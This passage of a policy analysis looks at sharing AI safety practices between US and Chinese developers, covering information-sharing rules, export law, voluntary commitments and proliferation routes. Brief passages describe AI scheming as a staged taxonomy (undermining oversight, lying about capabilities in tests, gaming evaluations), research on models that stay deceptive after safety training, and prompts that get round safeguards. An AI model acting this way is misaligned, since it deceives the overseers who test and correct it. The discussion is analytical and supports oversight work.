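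All ten companies in the original sample said they traded know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would call someone he had met at a conference. Some companies sent staff to help a competitor set up unfamiliar equipment, or trained its workers for free.

These engineers expected a favour in return for their know-how, although nobody kept exact accounts, and they avoided trading with people who had little to offer. They would not share anything they considered vital to their company's position. Quanex refused to trade at all because it believed it had nothing to learn from the others. It made specialty steels and said that secrecy was normal among its real competitors.

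Minimill staff did not always judge well what to share with competitors. One company had earned an extra $140 a ton because it was the only minimill that could roll steel into a particular shape. It apparently lost this advantage when its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at an industry meeting, which made its sales department furious.

The interviews show that trading was common, but von Hippel could not check the companies' descriptions of what they traded or measure how much trading hurt them. In smaller sets of interviews, he and his students found trading widespread among aerospace companies but rare or absent among makers of powdered-metal parts.

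### When trading pays

Von Hippel explained the pattern with a model in which two companies each have one piece of know-how that the other lacks. A piece is worth R to a company if both have it, and R + ΔR if only that company has it.

A piece of know-how is worth R to a company if its rival also has it, and R + ΔR if the rival does not. If two companies with one piece each trade, both end up with 2R. If neither shares, each keeps R + ΔR. If only one shares, it is left with R and the other gets 2R + ΔR. Regular trading is therefore worth more than secrecy when R is greater than ΔR, as long as the companies expect to deal with each other again and do not cheat.

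Suppose R is $10 million and ΔR, the value of exclusivity, is $4 million. Trading gives each company $20 million, and secrecy gives each $14 million. A company that cheats once gets $24 million, but it may lose later trades. If ΔR is $15 million instead, secrecy gives each company $25 million and trading is no longer worthwhile.

Consistent with this model, aerospace engineers said they usually shared know-how freely but stopped when their companies were about to compete for an important government contract. Rivals had no time to work out a solution themselves, so exclusive knowledge became more valuable. The engineers began sharing again after the government awarded the contract.

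Leading AI developers may more often be in the position of aerospace companies before a contract, because even a short lead matters to them, so they have a strong commercial reason to withhold their training methods. By contrast, von Hippel suggested that chemical companies can all benefit from sharing what they know about the dangers of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. This shared benefit from information about hazards may help explain why experts in the 2023 survey strongly supported sharing news of security incidents between AI developers.

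The model includes only the companies' own profits, so companies in it have no reason to withhold knowledge that is dangerous to the public but commercially unimportant. An AI engineer might guard a technique for making training cheaper yet freely describe a trick that gets around several companies' safeguards. Companies also cannot control where shared know-how goes next. Some minimills avoided sharing know-how with direct competitors, but knew that the companies they did tell might pass it on. Domestic AI companies could likewise leak know-how to a foreign rival without speaking to it.

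### Which AI practices are easiest to share

The nuclear and rocket cases suggest three questions about an AI practice: how complex it is, whether it can be separated from knowledge that improves performance, and whether someone can check what speakers disclose. The answers differ even among practices that developers might discuss at the same meeting.

| AI practice | Complexity | Separable from performance? | Ease of oversight |
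|---|---|---|---|
| requiring two people to approve each copy of the weights | low | yes | easy: staff can approve the wording in advance |
| warning another developer about an attack | low to moderate | usually | moderate: the warning may expose the sender's own defences |
| explaining how testers got the best performance from a model | low to high | rarely | hard: follow-up questions may reveal more than the prepared talk |
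| helping to diagnose a fault in a rival's model | high | rarely | hard: the advice itself may be the sensitive part |

These ratings are inferences from the older cases and from how the AI practices work, since nobody has tested them on recorded conversations between developers.

A simple practice can still be unsafe to share. The early nuclear lock was safe to share because it was simple and its principle did not improve the weapon. A prompt such as "think step by step" is even simpler, but it directly improves a model's performance, and an employee could reveal a secret prompt like it in one sentence.

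Complexity can protect know-how, because a listener may not be able to reproduce a difficult training method after an hour's conversation. But a difficult safety method would be just as hard to pass on, so a developer that wanted a rival to adopt one might have to send engineers to help. Those engineers would work with the rival's staff on its models and could easily end up improving the models' performance as well.

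## Rules that keep technical detail out of the discussion

People who organise a discussion can restrict its agenda, choose who attends and decide who receives each finding. Export and antitrust law add further limits. These measures work better on material that speakers prepare in advance than on their unprepared answers to questions.

### Setting the agenda

The simplest rule is to choose subjects that participants can discuss using public sources. Guest and Williams thought this could work even for recent safety research. For example, in one published experiment, language models trained to deceive people stayed deceptive after researchers applied existing safety techniques. Without mentioning their own systems, participants could discuss whether developers rely too much on those techniques. The rule stops helping when someone asks whether a participant's company has seen the same behaviour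 in its models.

Another rule is to describe the outcome a practice should achieve and leave out the steps, as Bucknall and colleagues proposed for written protocols. A speaker could say that testers should try as hard as a determined attacker would, without explaining which tools or prompts worked. This rule is harder to follow in conversation than in a document, because listeners naturally ask how to achieve the outcome.

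Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, advised organisers to set clear guidelines against sharing technical insights that could speed up AI progress, and to invite people likely to follow those guidelines. Organisers could also limit discussion to conceptual questions and consider leaving out researchers who work on the most capable models, unless their presence seems particularly valuable. Guest and colleagues admitted that separating safety from capabilities may be difficult in a detailed conversation.

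They also thought people should not overstate the danger. A researcher who wants to share an insight can already publish it or present it at a conference, while one who thinks sharing is harmful will probably be careful at a dialogue too, especially with people from a rival country. This is a good argument about deliberate sharing, but it does not cover accidental disclosure. An engineer who mentions that a published method failed at scale may not realise that she has shared a technical insight, so a guideline against sharing such insights will not stop her.

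### The Brookings proposal

In a July 2026 commentary for Brookings, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander proposed a modest, regular exchange of technical best practices as the agenda for the official US–China dialogue. Neither government would make its own precautions depend on a concession from the other. The two sides would compare how they assess and reduce three risks: help with cyberattacks; help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons; and unreliable behaviour, such as writing defective code, that could do catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure.

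MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to restrict its open-source models from the dialogue. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, once the two sides had rebuilt a minimum of trust. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander thought seeking such agreements would turn the dialogue into an arms control negotiation.

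When the US and Chinese governments met in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, led by White House and State Department officials, but China sent political and foreign policy officials. The talks drifted into politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore recommended that the United States send officials senior enough to match China's to future talks, together with technical experts from government agencies.

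These exclusions would keep out political disputes but not know-how. The Brookings proposal sets no limit on technical detail and says each side should "feel free to share the approaches and tools" it has developed. The suggested topics include testing protocols, red teaming and techniques for keeping models under control. Bucknall and colleagues saw more risk in joint work on evaluations than in general protocols, so although the proposal asks governments to promise little, it is less cautious about what their experts might say.

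Sending government experts instead of company engineers might not solve this. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) reports that the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on research, testing and evaluation. Government testers may therefore know companies' secrets as well as their own government's.

The two governments could keep the proposed topics and add a rule to keep technical detail out of the discussion. Delegates could bring written answers approved by technical reviewers and the relevant companies, and take unexpected questions home to answer later. This would be slow, and the delegates would lose some of the back-and-forth that makes a meeting more useful than a document.

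### Limiting what recipients may do

Member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, the association of American developers, signed an agreement in March 2025 that restricts what information they share and how they use it. Six have taken part in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three categories of information that the agreement covers:

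- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as the methods of someone trying to break into a developer's systems
- "capabilities of concern", the Forum's term for dangerous capabilities

Recipients may use the information only for certain safety and security purposes, including improving safeguards, preparing for incidents and designing evaluations. The sharing is voluntary and continuous. In incident reporting, by contrast, a company notifies an authority after a specific event, often because the law requires it. The Forum warns against letting participation in information sharing trigger incident-reporting obligations, because companies would then share less.

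The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum said in May that the exchange had led to concrete improvements in safety and security, but it did not describe any in enough detail for outsiders to check. An online comment titled *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how, or whether, the Forum enforces it.

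A limit on use works well for information with few other uses. A company that receives a list of jailbreaks can block them, but it probably can't use them to build a better product. The limit is weaker for elicitation methods, which a recipient could also use to improve its products. Engineers who read about them for a permitted purpose will remember them when they return to other work, and the company that shared them would have difficulty proving a breach.

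The Forum plans to try the arrangement with non-member AI companies. The arrangement would then depend more heavily on the limits on use, particularly if any new participants were abroad.

### One biological finding, three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum also published guidelines in March 2025 on who should receive which parts of a biological safety evaluation. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides the information into three tiers. Developers can publish the first tier, but should share the second only with trusted networks, which may include government agencies, researchers, important suppliers and other AI developers. The third is for those responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the model's developer and, where appropriate, government agencies.

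Suppose a company runs a controlled trial of an unreleased model. It finds that biology graduates who use the model correct many more mistakes in a procedure for growing a virus than graduates who use only the internet. The testers had fine-tuned the model and given it a tool for searching scientific papers. They also found a prompt that got round its safeguards. The guidelines would divide this finding roughly as follows:

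| Part of the finding | Who would normally receive it |
|---|---|
| the trial's question, its general design, the participants' training and the overall level of risk | the public |
| the fact that testers gave the model a tool, and how many hours they spent improving its performance | possibly the public |
| how the tool and the fine-tuning worked | trusted networks |
| a full description of how an attacker could use the model's help | trusted networks, or fewer people if the potential harm is very great |
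| the prompt that got round the safeguards | those who need it to respond |
| the data that made the model better at biology | the developer and others responsible for managing the risk |

What the company shares, and with whom, can depend on the results. If the model had given the graduates no help, some experts would want the company to publish more, so that others could check the claim that the model lacks the capability. If the model had crossed a danger threshold, the company might publish little more than the level of risk. It could share the prompt more widely after fixing the weakness, or after a set period such as 12 months.

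The guidelines are less clear about whether to name a vulnerable model. They recommend naming a model that is already public, so that outside experts can help reduce the risk. Elsewhere they say not to publish that a particular model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risks. A company that finds such a weakness in a public model would have to choose which recommendation to follow.

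The row on how the tool and the fine-tuning worked matters most to competing developers. The Frontier Model Forum put these elicitation methods in the middle tier because publishing them could help malicious users, although many of the experts it consulted favoured publication. But middle-tier information can be shared with other developers, who could use the methods in their own products. The guidelines protect the public from dangerous biology better than they protect a company's know-how from its competitors. They also don't establish whether a foreign developer could belong to a trusted network, which is the main question for a US–China exchange.

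### Reporting early signs before release

Pistillo and Stix, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, focused more on when developers share a finding. They argued that developers usually disclose dangerous capabilities too late, often only when they release a model. Their "zoning taxonomy" breaks each capability into simpler skills that a model must have first. A burglar, for instance, must be able to hold tools before he can learn to pick a lock, and to pick locks before he can open a vault. The taxonomy groups these skills into zones by how close they are to the dangerous capability.

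The worked example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the earliest zone, a model can reason about itself. In later zones, it can reason that people have power over it, and then that it needs to undermine their oversight. In zones closer to the danger, it can lie about its capabilities during tests, and in the last zone it can game evaluations without anyone noticing.

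Pistillo and Stix recommended four steps:

1. A developer reports one of these early skills when its own tests first find it, before releasing the model.
2. The report goes to a government AI safety institute. Pistillo and Stix chose these institutes because they have technical staff, do not compete with developers and mostly do not regulate them.
3. The institute protects the information more strictly as the skill gets closer to the dangerous capability, and classifies it if necessary.
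4. The institute warns its counterparts in other countries, provided they can keep the information secure. It can use a "tearline", a version of a secret report that gives the main point but leaves out sensitive sources and methods.

In the biological example, the company would tell an institute before its trial produced results, perhaps as soon as the model could correct mistakes in simple, harmless laboratory procedures. This would give the government more time to prepare, but a leak would also give rivals earlier notice of what the company was building. Other researchers had suggested waiting until release to share detailed results, because news of a new capability could intensify a race. Pistillo and Stix replied that a neutral institute could greatly reduce that danger by keeping the information confidential.

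Another weakness of their security rule is that it protects information according to how close a skill is to causing harm, rather than how much the report would help a competitor. A report on an early, harmless skill could describe a new training method and still receive the weakest protection. The Forum's tiers would handle this case better because they separate methods from results. An institute could use the zones to decide how soon a company should report, and the tiers to decide who sees each part of the report.

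The channels between countries would also be hardest to extend to rivals. Many of the arrangements that Pistillo and Stix cited as models are between allies, such as the European Union's agreements to exchange classified information with the United States and Britain. A tearline might still be useful between the United States and China. An American institute could warn that a model had learned to hide its abilities during a certain kind of test, without identifying the model or explaining how testers detected this. The warning would deliberately disclose a capability but pass on little know-how.

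### Export and antitrust law

US export rules can apply to conversations as well as shipments. At the start of 2025, the Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use goods and technology, treated telling a foreign person about controlled technology as a "release", even if the conversation took place in the United States. Whether the speaker needed a licence depended on the technology, the listener and the listener's country.

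The regulations excluded published information, meaning anything the public could obtain and freely pass on. This included papers, websites and talks at conferences open to the interested public, but saying something at an invitation-only dialogue did not make it published. A speaker who kept to published papers therefore complied with these regulations, though the rules for military technology could be stricter, as they were for the Long March reviewers.

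A provision for standards work also let American companies share some less sensitive technology with organisations on the Entity List, a US list of foreign bodies subject to trade restrictions, when developing a standard they intended to publish. This could help companies write a common protocol for testing models, but it did not give them general permission to explain how they train their models.

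The regulations were a poor substitute for agenda rules. The control list focused much more on chips and chipmaking equipment than on methods of training AI models, so an engineer might have been able to give a rival valuable know-how without breaking the law.

The government can also impose new restrictions quickly. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic an export control order restricting foreign access to the company's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, which it had released three days earlier. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved US users, according to Brookings. The order concerned access to models, but because rules can change this quickly, a company should check the current ones before each meeting.

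Antitrust law limits talks between competitors even when they are all American. Competitors may not agree to fix prices or hold back products, and exchanging plans for prices or releases can be evidence of such an agreement. The Forum says it designed its arrangement to comply with antitrust law.

Some uses of the Forum protect companies' profits as well as public safety, which could make the line harder to draw. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through it to detect Chinese competitors distilling their models, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. US officials had estimated that unauthorised distillation cost American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the same three companies plan to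 set up a standards body without government oversight.

### Away from the meeting table

Rules for a formal session have little force in informal conversations, such as those at dinner. Guest and colleagues recommended that organisers choose places where participants can share meals and excursions, because informal contact builds relationships. They also suggested splitting a deadlocked group into smaller ones and inviting some of the same people repeatedly. These measures can make a dialogue more productive, but they also create conversations that no facilitator hears, between people who increasingly trust each other.

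Guest and colleagues also suggested the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The rule helps people speak freely, but it does not stop a listener from taking a technical insight back to her employer, and it makes a leak harder to trace.

Some participants may also reveal something on purpose to build trust, as Guest and Williams noted. An agenda rule cannot prevent this, because the speaker breaks it knowingly. Organisers can tell participants that they don't need to exchange secrets to keep a dialogue going. According to Brookings (2026), its long-running dialogue series with Tsinghua has survived on mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

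Recruitment and espionage can happen even if no one says anything sensitive at the meeting. A foreign intelligence service could use the guest list to find people with access to unreleased models, copy data from a laptop left in a hotel room, or have someone befriend an engineer and offer her a consulting job a year later. Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer links to their government, on average, than American ones. They did not think this was a reason to exclude Chinese participants, but it means what an American says to a Chinese academic may reach Chinese officials.

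Guest and Williams left espionage out of their analysis and said they would welcome work on how much it matters. Their conclusion that best practices are a low-risk topic therefore does not establish that meeting to discuss them is equally safe. Two engineers could spend a day discussing published safety frameworks, reveal nothing, and still become better targets for espionage.

The omission matters most for people with valuable access, such as an engineer who can copy model weights. The same engineer may also have the most useful advice on testing.

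The risk that a meeting adds may still be small. Many engineers already attend international conferences and list their employers online, so a foreign intelligence service does not need a dialogue to find them. Companies can also send staff with blank laptops and phones, warn them about approaches from strangers, and choose people who have no access to model weights. None of the works on AI dialogues discussed here estimates how much risk would remain.

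## Whether the practices reduce proliferation once adopted

Guest and Williams thought that discussing best practices might reduce proliferation overall, despite the risk of leaks, because several of the practices would probably reduce it if developers implemented them. They gave three examples from the 2023 expert survey: protecting against espionage, meeting security standards and not open-sourcing unsafe models.

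For best-practice discussions to reduce proliferation, they have to make developers adopt a practice that they would otherwise have adopted later or not at all, and the practice has to leave fewer actors with dangerous capabilities. Either condition can fail while the other holds. If a company secures its model weights because a large customer insists on it, the discussions didn't cause the change. A company that starts red teaming after a discussion may still publish its model for anyone to download.

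### Sixteen companies and their promises

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included red-teaming their models, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased model weights.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments. A company got a point only if material it had published about itself by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

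The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 83.3% and Apple bottom with 13.3%. The results on security and information sharing were uneven:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| average score for protecting model weights | 17% |
| companies scoring zero for protecting model weights | 11 of 16 |
| belong to a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
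| belong to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 |
| share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 |

The paper also gives 22.9% for weight security in one place, but only 17% is compatible with the scores it reports for individual companies.

A low score here does not necessarily mean weak security. The companies had promised to protect their weights, not to publish how, and a detailed account could help a thief. Some of them also hardly develop their own models. The researchers looked for three measures: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. At least one company had documented each of these, so the others could probably disclose more.

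High scores can be misleading too. The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but many companies scored well because they make no models that produce either.

### Did meeting each other make a difference?

All six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024 scored higher than all ten that did not, with averages of 74.4% and 40.7%. This is the closest the study comes to evidence that talking to other developers leads companies to adopt the practices. The Forum's technical reports are a plausible mechanism, since they are intended partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments.

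But the members were also among the first to sign the commitments, and early signatories generally did better. Wang, Huang and colleagues suspected that these companies' business practices already fitted the commitments. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the Forum, scored 36.7%, but one company is far too small a sample to separate the effect of membership from that of existing enthusiasm for the commitments.

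The timing of membership is no more helpful. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum ten months after its founders and scored lower than any of them. This may be because they had had less time to learn from the others, or because the companies that cared most about safety founded the Forum.

Companies mostly earned the point for one indicator, sharing information on risks, by belonging to the Forum. That indicator was one of 30, so it explains only about three points of a 34-point gap.

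To find out whether discussion caused adoption, researchers would need to know what member companies did before they joined and compare them with similar companies that did not join. Wang, Huang and colleagues made the related recommendation that companies disclose what they changed because of a commitment.

### What Chinese developers promised

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, have experts red-team their models before each release or update, and tell the public about the models' limitations and risks.

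The text is weaker on the practices most relevant to proliferation. The companies promised to protect their training data, their users' data and their infrastructure, but did not mention model weights. They also promised "appropriate safety measures" when open-sourcing a model, without saying what these were or when a model would be too dangerous to publish.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argued that the Chinese commitments drew directly on those companies had made in Seoul seven months earlier, since the promises were similar and some of the wording was identical. The organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu AI signed there. The practice therefore seems to have spread between rivals, at least in what they promised. However, the Seoul commitments centred on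 thresholds of danger and what a company would do on reaching them, and the Chinese commitments left these out. Singer suggested that such thresholds may have seemed too restrictive when China wanted AI to boost its economy.

Others doubt that even the similarities mean much. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, called the December pledge a perfect example of "imagined convergence" between Chinese and Western concerns about safety.

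A second version followed in July 2025 (full text in Secrss 2025, a Chinese security news site). It added promises to assess and prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk settings and to exchange best practices on identifying, assessing and reducing risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state-backed think tank behind both versions, said it would use disclosure and testing to get companies to keep their promises.

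### What they have done since

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. It also counted DeepSeek as missing from the July version of the Chinese commitments. This absence may mean little, because the published text is written on behalf of the members of a national AI safety association and does not list any companies as signatories.

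The best evidence of adoption in China comes from the Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute. In July 2025, the lab and Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing the most serious AI risks, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. The tests covered dangers that Chinese researchers had seldom studied, such as models strategically deceiving people. The lab ran them on Inspect, the UK government's testing software.

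Chinese companies publish much less. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine large Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It found safety results for only 31 of those models, and only nine of the 31 had results available by launch. No major Chinese developer had published tests of a leading text model that covered all three of cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control.

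SemiAnalysis stressed that companies may have tested models privately. It also counted strictly, according to Arab48's Arabic-language report *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions, and it did not count general statements such as DeepSeek's that it conducts safety evaluations and attack tests.

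The 3.6% figure is a poor measure of whether companies kept their December 2024 commitments, because most of the years it covers came before then and the commitments did not require anyone to publish test results. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American developers. The count does show that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a Chinese developer has adopted a testing practice, so they would also struggle to tell whether a dialogue had persuaded it to do so.

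### Law, customers and incidents

Developers have many other reasons to adopt a practice. Chinese companies that offer generative AI to the public must complete a filing and registration process that resembles licensing, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. The process includes tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. A Chinese company that tests its models may simply be obeying the law, although the binding rules mainly govern applications and do not require developers to test for dangerous capabilities.

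Voluntary promises in China can also be hard to separate from regulation. The alliance behind the December commitments takes guidance from a government ministry. Working groups in the same alliance drew up recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, which Singer says became the basis for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs a pledge may therefore be preparing for a law it expects. Discussion can still matter, because experts who agree on a practice may later persuade a regulator to require it.

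Companies are also quick to disclose information that helps them attract customers. In the White House study, every company described what its models could do, which the researchers attributed to market forces, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for all the dangers named in the commitments.

Incidents may be the strongest influence. After Mythos exposed software weaknesses in the spring of 2026, the US Treasury worked with the 11 largest banks to make sure they repaired their systems, according to TechCentral. Neither the Treasury nor the banks needed a dialogue to persuade them to act. By October, incidents involving AI agents had intensified a debate about whether developers should slow down.

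None of this evidence isolates the effect of discussion. The strongest evidence for an effect is the Shanghai AI Lab's use of British software and the resemblance between the Chinese and Seoul commitments. But the software and the Seoul text are both public, so Chinese institutions may have learned from them by downloading and reading them, without a private meeting and the risk of leaks that comes with one.

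### Which practice blocks which route

If discussion leads a developer to adopt a practice, the effect on proliferation depends on how the dangerous capability would otherwise have spread.

| Practice | What it can reduce | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| securing model weights | theft | publication and distillation |
| withholding dangerous weights | open release | release of a similar model by another developer |
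| staged access | misuse through an online service | distillation, and misuse once access widens |
| sharing signs of distillation | distillation | well-disguised collection, and copying from open-weight models |
| risk assessments and capability tests | nothing directly | every route, unless someone acts on the result |
| third-party audits | nothing directly | every route, with more people given access |

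These practices mostly restrict who can obtain model weights or use the models, so developers who discuss them risk spreading know-how in the hope of reducing the other forms of proliferation.

### Keeping the weights from thieves

Good security stops a thief from getting a complete model without paying to train one, though how well a measure works depends on who the thief is. A rule that two employees must approve every copy might stop one dishonest engineer, but a foreign intelligence service could recruit both employees or break into the machine that stores the model. A company that has adopted "weight security" may therefore be protected only from amateurs.

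It is hard to observe how well security works. A company that reports no thefts may have excellent defences, or may have failed to detect a theft. The White House study recorded what companies had documented and did not test whether anyone could breach their defences.

Security also matters less when a thief has an easy alternative. If an open-weight model will match the targeted model within a few months, preventing the theft delays proliferation by only those months.

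Better security does not prevent proliferation when a developer publishes its model weights. An American expert could teach a Chinese company to guard a new model perfectly until launch, but the company would then put the weights online for everyone. The advice would protect only models the company kept closed, and open models during the short period before release.

### Deciding not to publish

Withholding a dangerous model would do more in such cases. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall treats the popularity of Chinese open-weight models as evidence that safeguards are limited when they depend on the developer.

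These models are no longer second-rate. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known ranking of how well models build the visible parts of websites, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). A model of that size will not run on a home computer, so a lone criminal would need to rent or steal computing power, but a government or a well-funded gang could run it.

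One developer that releases its model weights can undo the restraint of all the others. In a hypothetical case, five companies have equally dangerous models, and each independently has an 80% chance of keeping its weights private. The chance that all five do so is 33%. If a dialogue raises one company's chance to 90%, the overall figure rises to 37%. Persuading one developer has a large effect only when the others have already agreed to withhold their weights.

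China has not decided how open its models should stay. In a July 2026 speech, Xi called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argued that the government insists on both and has yet to settle the balance. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts had warned earlier that month that a policy change might be imminent. But the heads of Chinese labs said they had felt no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), even though Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones.

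The decision may therefore rest more with the Chinese government than with any company, so an official dialogue is a better place to raise it than a meeting of engineers. Yet the Brookings proposal for that dialogue would rule out pressing China to restrict open models. This makes diplomatic sense, because China might otherwise refuse to talk, but it leaves out the practice that could reduce proliferation most.

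### Letting some people in first

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can choose who uses the model and when. Under staged access, it starts with a small group, such as organisations that defend important software, and admits more users as it learns how people use the model and improves its safeguards.

In mid-July 2026, the US government still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users. This shows that it is feasible to limit a powerful model to some users. It is poor evidence that discussion leads to adoption, because the government ordered the restriction.

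Staged access helps most if defenders use the time to fix flaws. A flaw that the banks repaired in the spring is of no use to a criminal who gets a similar tool in the autumn. Without the repairs, the delay would only have postponed the attack. The US Treasury planned to move on from the largest banks to regional and community ones, which suggests that smaller institutions need a longer head start.

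The practice is also fairly safe to discuss, as Guest and Williams thought. If two companies compare how they verify a hospital or a security firm, a listener who learns the procedure will still need a genuine identity to pass. Sharing exactly how a company spots false identities would be riskier.

### Catching distillation

Distillation gets around both secure weights and restricted access, because someone copying a model can be a paying customer. No single request needs to look suspicious, so a developer has to look for patterns across requests, such as an unusually wide range of questions from one account, activity that continues day and night, or almost identical prompts sent under different names.

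Sharing these signs helps because a company collecting answers may spread its accounts across several developers. OpenAI might see only 2,000 suspicious accounts, for example, and Anthropic another 2,000. If one of them identifies the group behind its accounts and tells the other, both can close the group's accounts. Besides keeping their best models for selected customers, developers can show only a model's final answer and hide its reasoning, since the reasoning may be more valuable as training material.

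Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, and that about 4 billion can be enough for copying. If Anthropic had blocked 90% of the 100 billion, MiniMax would still have had 10 billion, and blocking 96% would have left it with 4 billion. A defence that catches most of the traffic could therefore achieve little, although it would make the copying slower and more expensive.

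Strict defences can harm honest customers. A company that uses a model to sort millions of documents may send almost identical requests all night, as an attacker might, and lose its account as a result.

This practice is also a poor subject for a dialogue with China. The companies that American developers accuse of distillation are Chinese, and telling a Chinese counterpart which patterns trigger an alarm might help those companies avoid them. American developers can still share the patterns among themselves, where discussion is most likely to help. Alarms cannot protect an open-weight model, because anyone can run it on their own machines and collect its outputs.

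### Tests and audits

The practices at the top of the expert survey, such as risk assessments and tests for dangerous capabilities, produce information. They reduce proliferation only if someone acts differently because of the results, for example by delaying a release, strengthening security or keeping the weights private.

An assessment led OpenAI to pause some internal work over GPT-6 Astra's possible cyber capabilities. Published test results can also influence people outside the company, but they may come too late. Of the 31 Chinese results that SemiAnalysis found, 22 became available only after launch. If those models were open-weight, outsiders would have learned of any worrying result too late to object.

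A test can do harm if a developer treats it as a formality. A company may find it easier to publish a model once it can say the model was tested, even if the test was weak.

Audits can also increase the risk of proliferation. Each outside auditor needs access to the model and perhaps to its internal workings, which adds people who could be bribed and computers that could be broken into. The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made with the US AI Safety Institute, for example, let it examine their models directly. The risk may be sensible, since a careful auditor can find weaknesses in the company's own security. But the audit reduces proliferation only if the company fixes those weaknesses and the auditor's own security is at least reasonably good.

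### Safer systems, bolder use

Even a practice that works as intended could increase the danger in another way. RAND compared safety technology to "seatbelts and brakes" that might help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". Americans had a similar worry about giving Pakistan better locks for its nuclear weapons.

Governments and companies hesitate to rely on AI systems they cannot control. According to this argument, if a safety practice makes a system more dependable, they will use it for more important work, including military work. RAND feared that this would make China a stronger competitor. It also feared that a system could become safe enough to deploy but remain unreliable enough to start a military crisis or cause an accident with effects beyond China's borders.

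A practice that makes a system safer can still lead to more accidents if an army then uses the system much more often. If the practice halves the chance of an accident per use but the army uses the system three times as often, the expected number of accidents rises by 50%. If the army uses it only one and a half times as often, the number falls by 25%. RAND did not estimate how much such practices would reduce the accident rate or increase use for AI, so the objection shows that accidents could increase but not that they are likely to.

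Bolder use means that the same actors rely more on a capability they already have, so it is different from proliferation. It still belongs in the account because the point of limiting proliferation is to prevent harm.

The objection also applies to some practices more than others. Training a model to follow orders reliably would make it more attractive to an army. Securing its weights would not make it better at choosing a target, but a company that has the safeguards its safety framework requires may feel entitled to build something more dangerous.

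### Third countries and non-state actors

Guest and Williams argued that some proliferation between the United States and China might be acceptable if it led to less proliferation to everyone else. They expected talks on preventing proliferation to reduce it overall, even if a little information passed between the two countries, because the two governments could stop others from obtaining dangerous systems. They reasoned partly that the more actors can build a powerful system, the more likely it is that at least one of them will be reckless or malicious.

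China already has highly capable developers, so a small leak might give it capabilities it would soon have developed anyway. A criminal group is much further behind and may never build a powerful model of its own, so preventing it from stealing or downloading one could make a lasting difference.

Statements by both governments in 2026 fit this argument. The protocol that Bessent described in May was aimed at non-state actors. In September, China said in its account of the Washington summit that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’*. The two aims overlap but are not the same, because a government can oppose misuse and still want its models to spread as widely as possible to people it considers legitimate users.

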